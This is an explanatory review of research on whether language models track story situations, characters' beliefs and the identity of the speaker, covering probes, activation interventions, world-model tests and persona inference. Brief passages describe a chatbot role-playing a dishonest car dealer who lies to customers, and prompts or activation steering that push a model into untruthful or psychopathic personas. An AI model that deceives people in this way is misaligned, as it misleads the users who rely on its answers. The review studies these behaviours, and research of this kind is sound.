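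A model could still use a simpler shortcut. In all the sample stories printed for the explicit task, the answer is the last place named in the last sentence that mentions the object. For the coin, that is the sentence in which Mia moves it to the basket. No object in these stories moves without being named, as the pen would if Mia carried the whole box into the garden. The results therefore support the updating criterion for locations, but they are weaker evidence that models combine facts from several sentences or infer what the text leaves out.

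### Why the format changed the verdict

A model needs one fact to say where the coin is, but to list what is in Box 2, it has to find every object that was put in the box, perhaps from several sentences, and leave out any that were later removed.

Tests also differ in how the model has to answer. The Pythia models did no better than chance on the explicit questions, even though the larger ones did well on the implicit ones. Post-training raised the explicit scores of OLMo 2 models by up to 52 points without improving their implicit scores, and the smallest model's implicit score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Post-training seems to have taught these models to express what they could already track. A test that accepts only a well-formed answer can therefore underestimate how well a small base model tracks what a text describes.

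Comparing two continuations can also overstate a model's ability. In one sample item, Dora has put a photo in a bag, and the wrong continuation has her take it out of a drawer that the story never mentioned. A model would get this right just by favoring places already mentioned. That preference can't explain all the results, since the smallest Pythia model barely beat chance overall, but it may have raised scores on the easier levels.

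The comparison with people also needs care, because the models had the whole story available when they answered, whereas people saw the story first and the question afterwards, under time pressure. Part of the models' advantage is therefore probably due to memory. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text.

Drożdż and Heilbron show that a model can track objects in a simple story without the specialised code training that earlier work had pointed to. Their results can't show whether code is necessary at all, because both model families saw some code in training. Kim and Schuster ran a harder test by adding an instruction that moved the contents of one box to another without naming them. GPT-3.5 still did better than a baseline that guessed from the objects mentioned with the box, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of changes grew.

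### What the characters know

The usual test of the speaker link is a false-belief task. In one example, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. When he comes back, he should look in the garage. In a matching true-belief version, he watches Marta move the wine and should look in the fridge.

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott used 192 such passages to test Pythia and OLMo 2 models at many points during training. They compared the probabilities the models gave to the two locations, and also asked plain factual questions, such as where the wine was at the end and who had moved it. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which did best, accuracy on the facts generally rose earlier and higher than accuracy on false beliefs. This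 order fits their view that tracking the facts is a prerequisite for tracking false beliefs. The largest Pythia model has almost as many parameters but was trained on about 300 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion, and it never showed the same improvement, so size alone wasn't enough.

The wording of the last sentence mattered a great deal, however. These are the OLMo 2 model's average scores over pre-training:

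| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
| David missed the move | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| David saw the move | 50.3% | 78.1% |

The verb "thinks" makes the old location more likely whether or not David knows about the move. The 29.5% score rose to slightly above chance by the end of the main pre-training stage, and post-training improved it further, but the effect of "thinks" remained.

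Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026, *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*) found the same pattern in 17 open models tested on the same passages. They trace it to ordinary usage, since people tend to say that someone "thinks" something when it may be wrong and "knows" it when it is right. The verb affects human readers in a similar way, so some of the shift may be sensible. But the shift also distorts the scores. Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, so a test containing only false-belief stories would exaggerate their progress.

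Usage does not easily explain how the OLMo 2 model responded when Rivière and colleagues asked about Marta. She moved the wine to the fridge herself, so she must know it is there. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model gave more probability to the garage. David's ignorance of the move also shifted its predictions about Marta towards the garage, as if it had attributed his false belief to her. The model could predict David's false belief, but when asked who had originally put the wine in the garage, it favoured Marta over David, even though his belief depends on his having put it there.

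This is weak support for the speaker link. The model's predictions depend on what characters have seen, but it mixes up the characters, and its answers fail the paraphrase criterion because changing a verb can reverse them. These open models are also well behind the best current systems. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite earlier studies in which large commercial models matched adults on false-belief tests, and others in which small wording changes made models fail questions they had answered correctly.

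### Time, motives and whole novels

Most of this evidence concerns where things are, but readers also have to track when things happen, and stories don't always tell events in order. If a story describes a job interview and later mentions that the application "had actually been shortlisted in July", the reader has to place the shortlisting before the interview. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote and annotated 360 narratives and asked five recent models, mostly lightweight and inexpensive ones, to reconstruct the complete timeline by choosing one of 13 relations, such as "before", "during" or "overlaps", for every pair of events.

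The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, got 45% of the relations right under the strict scoring rule, while always answering "before" would have scored 61%. Most of the shortfall came from formatting, because the answer was a large grid and one symbol too many or too few invalidated a whole row. On the relations that counted as answered, DeepSeek was right 75% of the time, against 59% for always answering "before". The models rarely recognised overlapping events and did worst on flashbacks, which suggests they relied partly on the order in which the stories mentioned events. The task is hard for people too, since the annotators' own timelines contained contradictions in 32 of the stories.

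Motives are harder to score. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on why a character did something, given the story so far, using 1,000 picture stories with written context. In one, Debbie sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for her phone. The expected answer is curiosity at first, but it changes to missing the people she loves when a later picture shows family photos on the screen. None of the eight models chose exactly the right set of motives more than 39% of the time, and none was consistent across whole stories. When captions replaced the pictures, Grok-4.1-Fast's score fell only slightly, from 31.9% to 30.6%, while Gemini-3-Flash's fell from 35.7% to 13.6%.

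Low scores here may not always mean poor understanding. For Debbie's first reach, the benchmark marks as wrong the option that she wanted to check for anything urgent, which many readers would find at least as plausible as curiosity. The benchmark still tests whether a model revises its view of a character's motive as evidence comes in, which the location tasks can't test.

Understanding a novel requires integrating much more information. *Attention Flows* (2026) compares human and model summaries of 150 novels and reports systematic differences in which parts of each book they drew on. The models' selections aren't necessarily worse, but the differences suggest that a model that accurately tracks a five-sentence story may not grasp a whole book as a human would.

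### Right answers for other reasons

A model can also match people at judging the order of passages from a novel without following its story. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of 50-word passages from Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* to 97 people who had recently finished the book, and asked which passage came first. Two Llama 3.1 models did the same task with the full text in their context. People and models both did better when the passages were further apart. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, and the larger model did better than people at one range of distances.

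Pink and colleagues then cut the novel into blocks of four sentences, shuffled them, and asked about the order of passages in the scrambled text. The models did about as well as before, even though the scrambled text no longer had a plot. They could apparently judge where in the text a passage had appeared without working out when its events happened in the story, so their earlier success is not good evidence that they had followed the plot.

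The boxes task has the same ambiguity. A correct list for Box 2 could come from a record that the model updates after every sentence, or from a search through the text once the question names the box. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of several models and found evidence for a search. The models' answers alone could not have distinguished the two, and they do not test the effect-on-output criterion.

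## What do probes and interventions reveal inside the models?

Correct answers don't show how a model reached them, so researchers also read or change the model's activations. Most of their experiments test the situation link. A few look at what characters know, which is part of the speaker link, but those characters are people in a story the model answers questions about, not the person whose words it predicts next.

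### Beakers of coloured liquid

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tried to read a described situation from the activations of two models, BART and T5. Their texts list the contents of seven beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. They trained the models further on such texts, then fitted a linear probe to predict each beaker's final contents from the activations for the words that first described that beaker. The part of the model they probed processes the whole text at once, so the activations for an early word can reflect later events.

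The probe got 75.0% of the beakers right for BART and 75.5% for T5, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed and 64.9% for a probe on an untrained network. It got all seven beakers right in only 7.6% of texts with BART and 14.3% with T5.

Even the lead over the baselines was weak evidence of tracking. A probe can be right about a beaker without any tracking if the beaker never changed, or if it ended up empty, because "drain the fourth beaker" gives the answer whatever the beaker held before. Kim and Schuster found that these easy cases made up 87.6% of the data. The probe was right about 86.8% of them but only 3.1% of the others, where the answer depended on both the starting contents and a later change.

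The 2021 paper also reported an intervention, which is better evidence. Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts with the same starting contents, one ending by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They then replaced the part of the first text's activations that described the second beaker with the matching part from the other text. No text had produced this mixture, but if activations represent the state of each beaker, the mixture should represent both as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unmixed activations. BART showed the same pattern at lower rates.

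So something in those activations affected the output. But every altered beaker was drained, and Kim and Schuster point out that this experiment has similar problems to the probe. We would expect the same result from a model that only marks a beaker as drained and can't work out that two units of green plus one of red makes three.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Suppose that a tiny network is about to predict the number that Mr Ortiz, the patient who wants to be home for a wedding, gives for his pain. It holds two activations. One, w, is 1 if he wants to leave hospital and 0 if he doesn't. The other, c, is 1 if the text ends with the words "call it a" and 0 if it doesn't. The network scores the answer "three" like this:

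score = 0 × w + 5 × c

The network gives the answer we expect, and a probe could read w perfectly, but changing w from 1 to 0 leaves the score at 5. Changing c instead drops the score to 0. The network's prediction of "three" therefore depends on the phrase, not on whether Mr Ortiz wants to leave.

A real network could easily end up like this, because it computes activations that help with many predictions. It might carry w because his wish to leave affects what he later says to his granddaughter, but not use w to predict the number.

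### Paul tried to call George

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, followed information through a network from the word that settles a question to the answer. They used pairs of sentences like this one:

> Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't [successful / available].

The blank refers to Paul if the last word is "successful" and to George if it is "available". A reader can't tell this from the grammar alone and has to know that the caller is the one who succeeds or fails, while the person called is the one who may be unavailable.

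They studied several models but concentrated on ALBERT, which fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. They ran both sentences and recorded the activations for every word at every layer. Then they reran the "successful" sentence, replaced the activations for one word at one layer with those from the "available" sentence, and let the computation continue. Repeating this for each word and layer showed which words carried the information that decided the answer at each layer.

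To measure the effect, they compared the model's preference for the correct name before and after the swap:

y = P(Paul) / P(George)  and  effect = y before / y after

For example, if the model gives Paul 0.6 and George 0.2 before the swap, y is 3. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.4 afterwards, y falls to 0.5, and the effect is 3/0.5 = 6. An effect of 1 means the swap did not change y.

In the early layers, swapping the activations for the last word strongly shifted the answer towards the other name. This effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps at the blank started to affect the answer at layer 6, swaps at the remaining words of the sentence at layer 7, and swaps at the two names at layer 9. In the Paul and George example, "tried to call" and the comma after it were among the places where swaps had an early effect. The information apparently spread from the last word to the rest of the sentence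 before it reached the names.

Yamakoshi and colleagues also studied attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another's. Of ALBERT's 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one place. Two of them carried information from the last word to the rest of the sentence, and two others brought it to the names. In the final layer, another head linked the blank to one of the names, and this link determined the answer.

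The study included controls because any swap might disturb the answer. When the two sentences ended in synonyms, such as "accessible" and "available", swapping had no significant effect. Another control hid the last word so that grammar determined the answer, as in "They tried to call George but ___ weren't". The information then took a shorter route, mostly straight from the verb to the blank. ALBERT therefore seems to use partly different routes for grammar and for knowledge about phone calls.

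This is much stronger evidence for the situation link than the beaker probe, because the researchers changed the activations and the answer changed in the predicted direction. But they doubt whether their finding deserves the name "situation model". If the blank "was tasty", for example, a model could prefer "pie" to "boat" without using the rest of the sentence. An additional analysis suggested that such preferences did not explain the results. Even so, choosing between two names may require only a minimal representation of the situation. ALBERT got both sentences right in 31.5% of the 200 pairs, compared with 94.1% for people. The main analysis covers pairs it got right, so it describes how the network reaches correct answers.

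### Keeping people's facts apart

A model also has to connect the right facts to the right people, which researchers call binding. If a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, a model that represents all four names but doesn't bind them correctly could still place Bob in Paris.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives the members of each pair a shared label. In their account, the activations for a name or a country are a sum of two vectors (lists of numbers):

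name: f(Alice) + b(0)  country: g(France) + d(0)

name: f(Bob) + b(1)  country: g(Thailand) + d(1)

The vectors f and g carry the identity of the person or country. The vectors b and d carry the label, which is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks up the country with the same label as Bob.

If this is right, researchers should be able to change who lives where without touching the names or the countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many texts. They then added it to the activations for one country and subtracted it from those for the other. These are the results for the version of Meta's LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, scored against what the text actually said:

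| Labels switched | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Switching the countries' labels made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Switching the names' labels as well restored the original answers, because the pairs matched again. General damage to the network would not easily explain these results, and accuracy stayed at 97% or above when the researchers used random vectors instead.

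Feng and Steinhardt found such labels in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, and labels from one task worked in others. However, one model solved a question-answering task differently. According to more recent work that Tang and colleagues cite, models combine at least three binding mechanisms, depending on the context.

Binding also affects what a probe can establish. A probe that detects "Bob" and "Paris" has not yet detected that Bob lives in Paris. A propositional probe must also check which name is bound to which city.

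Binding helps a model meet the integration criterion, but binding alone isn't a situation model. A table of names and cities also contains bindings, but it doesn't represent Mr Ortiz's reason to lie.

### What Bob knows about Carla's cup

To say what a character believes, a model has to bind facts to that character as well as to objects. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied this with short stories. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person couldn't know.

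Their main model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For a question about Carla and her cup, they propose that it works like this:

1. While processing the story, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the activations for the word "coffee", where they sit beside that drink's own label.
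3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it brings their labels to the end of the text and finds the drink stored with matching labels. This gives it "second drink" but not yet the word "coffee".
4. It uses "second drink" to go back and fetch "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model puts one copy of a label next to the information it may need and carries another to where the question appears. When the copies match, the model can retrieve the information.

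The account makes an odd prediction, which they tested with a second story in which Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. They replaced the activations at the end of the first text with those from the end of the second. Doing this after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, as we would expect if the model had already retrieved the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer".

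"Beer" is the wrong answer to both questions, but it is the answer to expect if the activations at that stage contain only "first drink", because the model would then retrieve the first drink in the first story, which is beer. If the activations had already contained the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea". The result is therefore good evidence for the proposed steps.

Other versions of the story include whether one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues took activations from a version where Bob can watch Carla and put them into one where he can't. This could change the answer about Bob from "unknown" to the drink in Carla's cup. In layers 10 to 23, replacing the activations for the sentence about who can see whom was enough. After layer 31, replacing those for the question and answer was enough. In the layers between, they had to replace both, which fits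 the idea that two copies of a label must match.

These experiments support part of the speaker link, since activations that encode who saw what can change what the model says a character knows. But the characters in these stories are never mistaken, because Bob knows what he put in his own bottle and either sees or doesn't see what Carla does. When he can't see her, the model can answer about his bottle just by retrieving what he put there, without representing beliefs separately from actions. The versions in which he watches Carla are a better test, but the researchers could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves in them. They found that the mechanism generalises to another set of belief stories, and they report results for two other models, one much larger and one smaller.

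### Following changes

Zwaan and other psychologists think that readers revise their situation model as events happen. It would be difficult for a language model to do this one event at a time inside the network, because the network has a fixed number of layers. If each layer handled one event, a long story would have more events than the network has layers.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated how models get round this. They trained models to predict the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements, as in a shell game. Suppose there are four rearrangements, a, b, c and d. Instead of applying them in turn, a network can group them:

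(a then b) then (c then d)

One layer works out the combined effect of a and b and, at the same time, that of c and d. The next layer combines the two results. The number of rearrangements covered doubles with each layer, so four layers are enough for 16. With 16 rearrangements, a probe at layer 3 should be able to read the correct order after the first 3 if the network works step by step, but after the first 8 if it groups them.

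Li, Guo and Andreas found that the models consistently learned to group the changes, and found no evidence that any model simulated them step by step. Some models first used a shortcut, checking whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. These models had trouble carrying out the remaining steps reliably, and the method a model learned sometimes made a large difference to its performance on long sequences.

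But these models were trained specifically on the puzzle. As Drożdż and Heilbron note, the results show that this kind of network can track changes efficiently, but not that it does so when processing ordinary language.

Tang and colleagues used sentences closer to ordinary English, about objects in seven boxes, and mainly studied a Code Llama model with 13 billion parameters. At the last word before the answer, they used one set of probes to find the location of every object and another to find only the contents of the box being asked about. For objects that the text had mentioned, the first set was right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. The second was right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. Probes for a box's earlier contents did not work best in earlier layers, which they should have if the network replayed the changes in order.

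The model seems to gather the relevant information about a box when that box is queried, rather than keep an up-to-date record of all seven. Such a record may still exist, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. However, Tang and colleagues found further evidence in how the model handles removals.

After the sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe could detect from the activations at either "jar" or "2" that the jar had left the box. Erasing this information only at "jar" made the jar reappear in the model's answer, while erasing it only at "2" did not. The model therefore didn't use the information at "2", even though a probe could read it.

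This has practical consequences, because the signal that the model uses is attached to the object and not to the pairing of object and box. It marks the jar as gone, but not as gone from Box 2. In the original boxes test, the model gets away with this because there is only one of each object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail on texts where the box matters, and wrote 300 examples of each of three kinds. The table gives the share of answers in which the object wrongly went missing:

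| Situation | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. The text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The instruction about the hat is impossible to carry out, and some people might also decide that the hat is gone. The pills are a fairer test, because no careful reader would think that taking a pill out of one box removes the pill in another. Erasing the removal signal brought back the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures with hats and pills, but less often with the peach, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

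This experiment gives the clearest evidence, among those on changing situations, that an internal representation drives the output, because Tang and colleagues used that representation to predict mistakes that nobody had tested for. The experiment is also evidence against a full situation model, in which each pill would have its own place.

### Training a model to describe the situation

If models don't keep a good record of the situation by themselves, developers can train them to write one. Li, Nye and Andreas (2022), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, tried this in two ways. They gave BART extra training with two goals at once:

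maximise log p(T′ | T) + log p(S | T)

Here T is the text so far, T′ is what comes next, and S is a written description of the situation, such as which doors are locked. The first term is ordinary language modelling. The second trains the network to form activations from which it can also produce the description. With GPT-3, they left the network unchanged and used examples in the prompt to get it to write a description of the situation before continuing the text.

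The models were tested on a text adventure game, where the next action has to be possible, and on judging whether five-sentence stories were physically plausible. With 500 annotated descriptions, BART made 4% fewer coherence errors in the game and 7% fewer on the stories. The annotations could be as useful as training on 9,000 more sentences of plain text. GPT-3's errors fell by 8.2% in the game with 12 descriptions in the prompt, and by 7.6% on the stories with 20.

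The improvements suggest that a better representation of the situation leads to better continuations. They are less direct evidence than an intervention, since extra training can change a network in many ways. For GPT-3, the description is part of the context, so the experiment shows that a model can use a situation described in words. It doesn't show what the model represents when nobody asks for a description.

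### Good predictions from a bad map

A model can also predict well with a poor representation of the world that produced its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan, without giving them a map. The next turn they predicted was legal nearly 100% of the time, they usually found the shortest route between two junctions, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

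However, the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions looked little like Manhattan. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. The models' route-finding also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show how a program can predict legal moves well with an inaccurate model of the board. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each, and they may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Checking one move at a time can't reveal that the program lacks this information, because nearly all positions allow the same next moves.

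They therefore propose tests that look further ahead. If two routes lead to the same junction, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different junctions, it should recognise which longer sequences of turns are possible from one but not the other. The taxi models did badly on these tests. Models trained on the board game Othello, and existing large language models given logic puzzles, were also much less coherent than simpler tests had suggested.

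The Othello result is notable because some of the best evidence for world models had come from that game. Drożdż and Heilbron cite studies in which models trained only on lists of moves developed internal representations of the board. These representations supported predictions even for positions that could not arise in a real game. A model may therefore have a board representation that affects its moves and still treat equivalent positions inconsistently.

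Vafa and other colleagues later studied planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Their model predicted orbits accurately. To find out what it had learned about their cause, they gave it a small amount of new data about forces and looked at how it extrapolated. The force law they recovered was nonsensical and nothing like Newton's law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why, notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data. It compares the difference between predicting orbits and learning their cause to the difference between Kepler, who described the shape of orbits, and Newton, who explained them.

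These failures only partly apply to prose. The taxi model had to infer one fixed map from millions of turns and store it permanently in its parameters. A story usually describes most of the situation, and the model needs to represent it only while processing that text. Failing to discover gravity from orbits is weak evidence about whether a model can keep track of Mia's coin. It is more relevant to what a model infers from general knowledge, such as why an injury happened, because a rule that fits familiar cases may give the wrong answer in an unusual one.

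The warning about testing carries over more directly. Adding a second pill in another box showed that Code Llama's method had worked only because the usual tests never required a better one, roughly as detours had shown for the taxi models. Comparing continuations would also suit stories, since it is a stricter version of the paraphrase criterion. If two versions of the hospital passage leave Mr Ortiz in the same position, a model should make the same predictions about him after either one, both for the next word and for several sentences afterwards.

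## Do models infer who is speaking from the text?

The stories about Bob and Carla named their characters, but most texts don't introduce the person whose words the model has to produce next. Someone writing a forum post rarely begins by explaining that they are a retired engineer who distrusts doctors. Readers work this out from the post's content and style, and a language model that could do the same would predict the rest of the post better.

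### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas tested the idea in a miniature world with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article in this world's encyclopedia has a single author and lists ten statements that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network to predict them, without labels showing who wrote each one.

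Of the articles the network wrote, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author, close to the equal shares in the training data. A network that learned only how common each statement is would have mixed the two sets freely, because the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. Assuming each token is one statement and the two sets are equal in size and don't overlap, a perfect reader would score about the same, because an O-type author's first five statements all come from a single set about one time in 16.

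In an intervention, the network started from the average activations for A-type articles and produced A-type statements 89% of the time. So in this simplified setting, where each author is only a list of beliefs, the network infers the type of author from the text, and that inference affects what it writes.

In Andreas's fuller account, a writer's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, which leads to words. Training data contain only the words, so a network has to infer the rest. Product reviews are a convenient test because reviewers disagree about a product's quality, while each review is mostly consistent with itself. In 2017, researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that a single number in its activations tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. On film reviews, this number predicted whether the rating was positive or negative with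 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen a rating in training. Fixing the number at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews.

Other evidence comes from changing only the prompt. One test uses questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. When the prompt presented the answers as the careful work of a Professor Smith, the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. After a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. Neither prompt contained the relevant facts, so the models must have had access to true answers that they didn't usually give. Andreas accepts that all these results concern narrow aspects of an author's mind, and that the models of 2022 often failed to infer even those.

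### Simulators and role play

The simulator account, which the pseudonymous writer Janus set out in 2022, compares a trained language model to the laws of physics. The laws apply everywhere and have no aims, although some of the things they govern, such as animals, have aims. Similarly, the model is a rule for getting from the text so far to the next token, and this rule generates the characters who appear as the text grows. Supporters call these characters simulacra. For example, the same rule can generate both a villain's plot to take over the world and the villain's defeat in the last chapter.

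On this account, asking what "the model" believes about the shape of the Earth makes little sense, because the answer depends on which character the prompt leads it to simulate. The account is also broader than the one Andreas defends, since its simulacra include storms, crowds and furniture as well as people with beliefs and intentions.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe what a chatbot does as role play. Its context opens with a description of a character and perhaps some sample dialogue, and the most plausible continuation is whatever that character would say. They warn that the term "role play" suggests an actor who has studied one part in advance. They think improvised theatre is a better comparison, because the character takes shape during the performance.

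Shanahan and colleagues explain this with the game of 20 questions. A person playing the game picks an object at the start and sticks to it. They argue that a chatbot doesn't pick one, but gives answers consistent with its earlier answers and names an object only when the guesser gives up. If the guesser then regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. They say roles work the same way, in that the model never commits to one character, and a range of characters remains compatible with the text at each point. They add that a chatbot could avoid the problem in the game by recording its object in notes hidden from the user.

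The same idea suggests a way to distinguish kinds of falsehood. Suppose a chatbot whose training data ended before the 2022 football World Cup says France are the champions. An honest, well-informed person would have said the same in 2018. If we regenerate the reply many times, a chatbot playing that person should keep naming France, whereas one that is making things up should give a different answer each time.

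The accounts differ most in what evidence could count against them. Only Andreas claims that a model internally represents the speaker, and he would be wrong if probes never found any trace of a speaker's beliefs, or if changing those traces never changed the output. These results would not refute the simulator account, because it leaves open how the network stores what it has learned. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. They want a vocabulary that lets us describe a chatbot as deceptive or frightened without treating it as a person. They also write mainly about base models, and say it is unclear how well the distinction between simulator and character holds after post-training.

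### The speaker's surroundings

A model could in principle represent only the speaker. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, find this implausible, at least for larger models, because what people write depends so heavily on what is happening around them. For example, we could know everything about the character of Mr Ortiz, the patient with the new hip, including how stubborn he is and how much he loves his granddaughter. We would still have no reason to expect him to say "three" unless we also knew about the surgeon's rule and the date of the wedding.

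If this is right, a network that learns to predict speakers must also learn about their situations. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to represent things in less detail the further they are from the speaker, because those details improve its predictions less. A model predicting Mr Ortiz would represent the ward in fair detail but the hospital's finances hardly at all.

A model can also infer in the other direction, from what someone does to what must have happened around them, and the inference depends on what it knows about that person. One of the paper's examples is about its first author, Evan Hubinger, moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he is going home to his family, but one that knows he grew up there might infer that there has been an earthquake.

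Some roles also require a model to track what other people know. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One knows only the car's mileage, and the other knows only its age. To stay in character, the chatbot has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. A model that had learned only that dealers exaggerate would eventually tell a customer something the customer knew was false.

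All this concerns what an ideal predictor would need and doesn't establish what any existing network does. Hubinger and colleagues list "a loose collection of heuristics" among the possibilities for what a language model might be. The OLMo 2 model had most of the facts about the moved wine but still mixed up what David and Marta knew.

### Weighing up possible speakers

If a model infers the speaker from the text, it will usually be uncertain, and its prediction should reflect every candidate in proportion to how likely that candidate is:

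p(next | context) = Σ p(persona | context) × p(next | persona, context)

The sum is over all the personas who might be speaking. In each term, the first factor is the persona's weight given the context, and the second is the probability that this persona would produce the next word.

Suppose an anonymous account has been posting about the night sky. From the posts so far, the author is a science teacher with probability 0.9 and a flat-earth enthusiast with probability 0.1. Then comes a sentence that the enthusiast would be 20 times likelier to write, perhaps one that puts scare quotes around "astronauts". To update the weights, we multiply the enthusiast's by 20 and rescale the two so that they add up to one:

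teacher = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.31

A second such sentence multiplies the enthusiast's share by 20 again, and the teacher's drops to about 0.02. To turn these weights into predictions, suppose that after "The Earth is", the teacher would write "flat" with probability 0.01 and the enthusiast with probability 0.8.

| Evidence so far | Teacher | Enthusiast | Probability of "flat" |
|---|---|---|---|
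| Earlier posts only | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| One suspicious sentence | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Two suspicious sentences | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The formula therefore predicts that evidence about the speaker accumulates over a conversation. Several weak hints can together reverse the conclusion about who is speaking, even if nobody ever mentions a role.

The model's own words count as evidence too. At the start, the model has a 9% chance of writing "flat". If it does, the teacher's share falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the model will probably continue as the enthusiast. If it writes anything else, the teacher's share rises to 0.98. Weighted by their probabilities, these two outcomes still average 0.9. A model that followed the formula and continued only its own text should therefore settle into one persona or the other, but it shouldn't drift systematically towards either. A systematic drift would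 need another cause, such as what the user says.

Anyone can make the formula fit any set of predictions by choosing the personas afterwards, so it only becomes a claim about language models once someone measures how the weights change.

### Up to 128 answers in character

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled the context of a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with questions and the answers that a particular persona would give. Each yes-or-no question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The five personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers then asked the model a new question and recorded the probability of the answer that fitted the persona.

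With few examples, the probability hardly moved. Then it climbed steeply and levelled off near the top, before the number of examples reached 128. The weights in the formula behave in the same way. An unlikely persona needs a good deal of evidence before it affects the predictions, and once its odds are about even, a little more evidence makes a large difference. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the results with this equation:

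log odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α) + a × m

Here b is the starting log odds, N is the number of examples and γ is the strength of the evidence. The discount α makes each new example count for less than the one before. In the last term, which describes steering, m is how strongly the researchers pushed the activations in the persona's direction and a is how much effect this has. The equation's predictions correlated at r = 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data left out of the fitting. The equation also predicted how many examples it would take for the model to adopt the persona (r = 0.97).

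The flat-earth example applied no discount, so every suspicious sentence counted in full. If α were 0.5, the second sentence would add only about 40% as much evidence as the first, and the teacher's share would be 0.12 instead of 0.02. Personas would still take over, but more gradually than exact updating predicts.

Steering shifted the whole curve, so the model needed fewer examples when pushed towards the persona and more when pushed away from it. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change in the starting odds, because steering affects the model in the same way whatever the examples are. This makes the experiment somewhat relevant to the output link. However, steering typically worked at only one or a few layers and within a limited range of strengths, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

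A more basic difficulty is that Bigelow and colleagues infer the model's "belief" in a persona from its answers, so a close fit shows only that the answers change as they would if the model were weighing up speakers. They got similar results on a task with no persona, in which the model had to label sentences from financial news after the researchers switched the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The equation may therefore describe how models pick up any pattern from examples, not just patterns that belong to a speaker.

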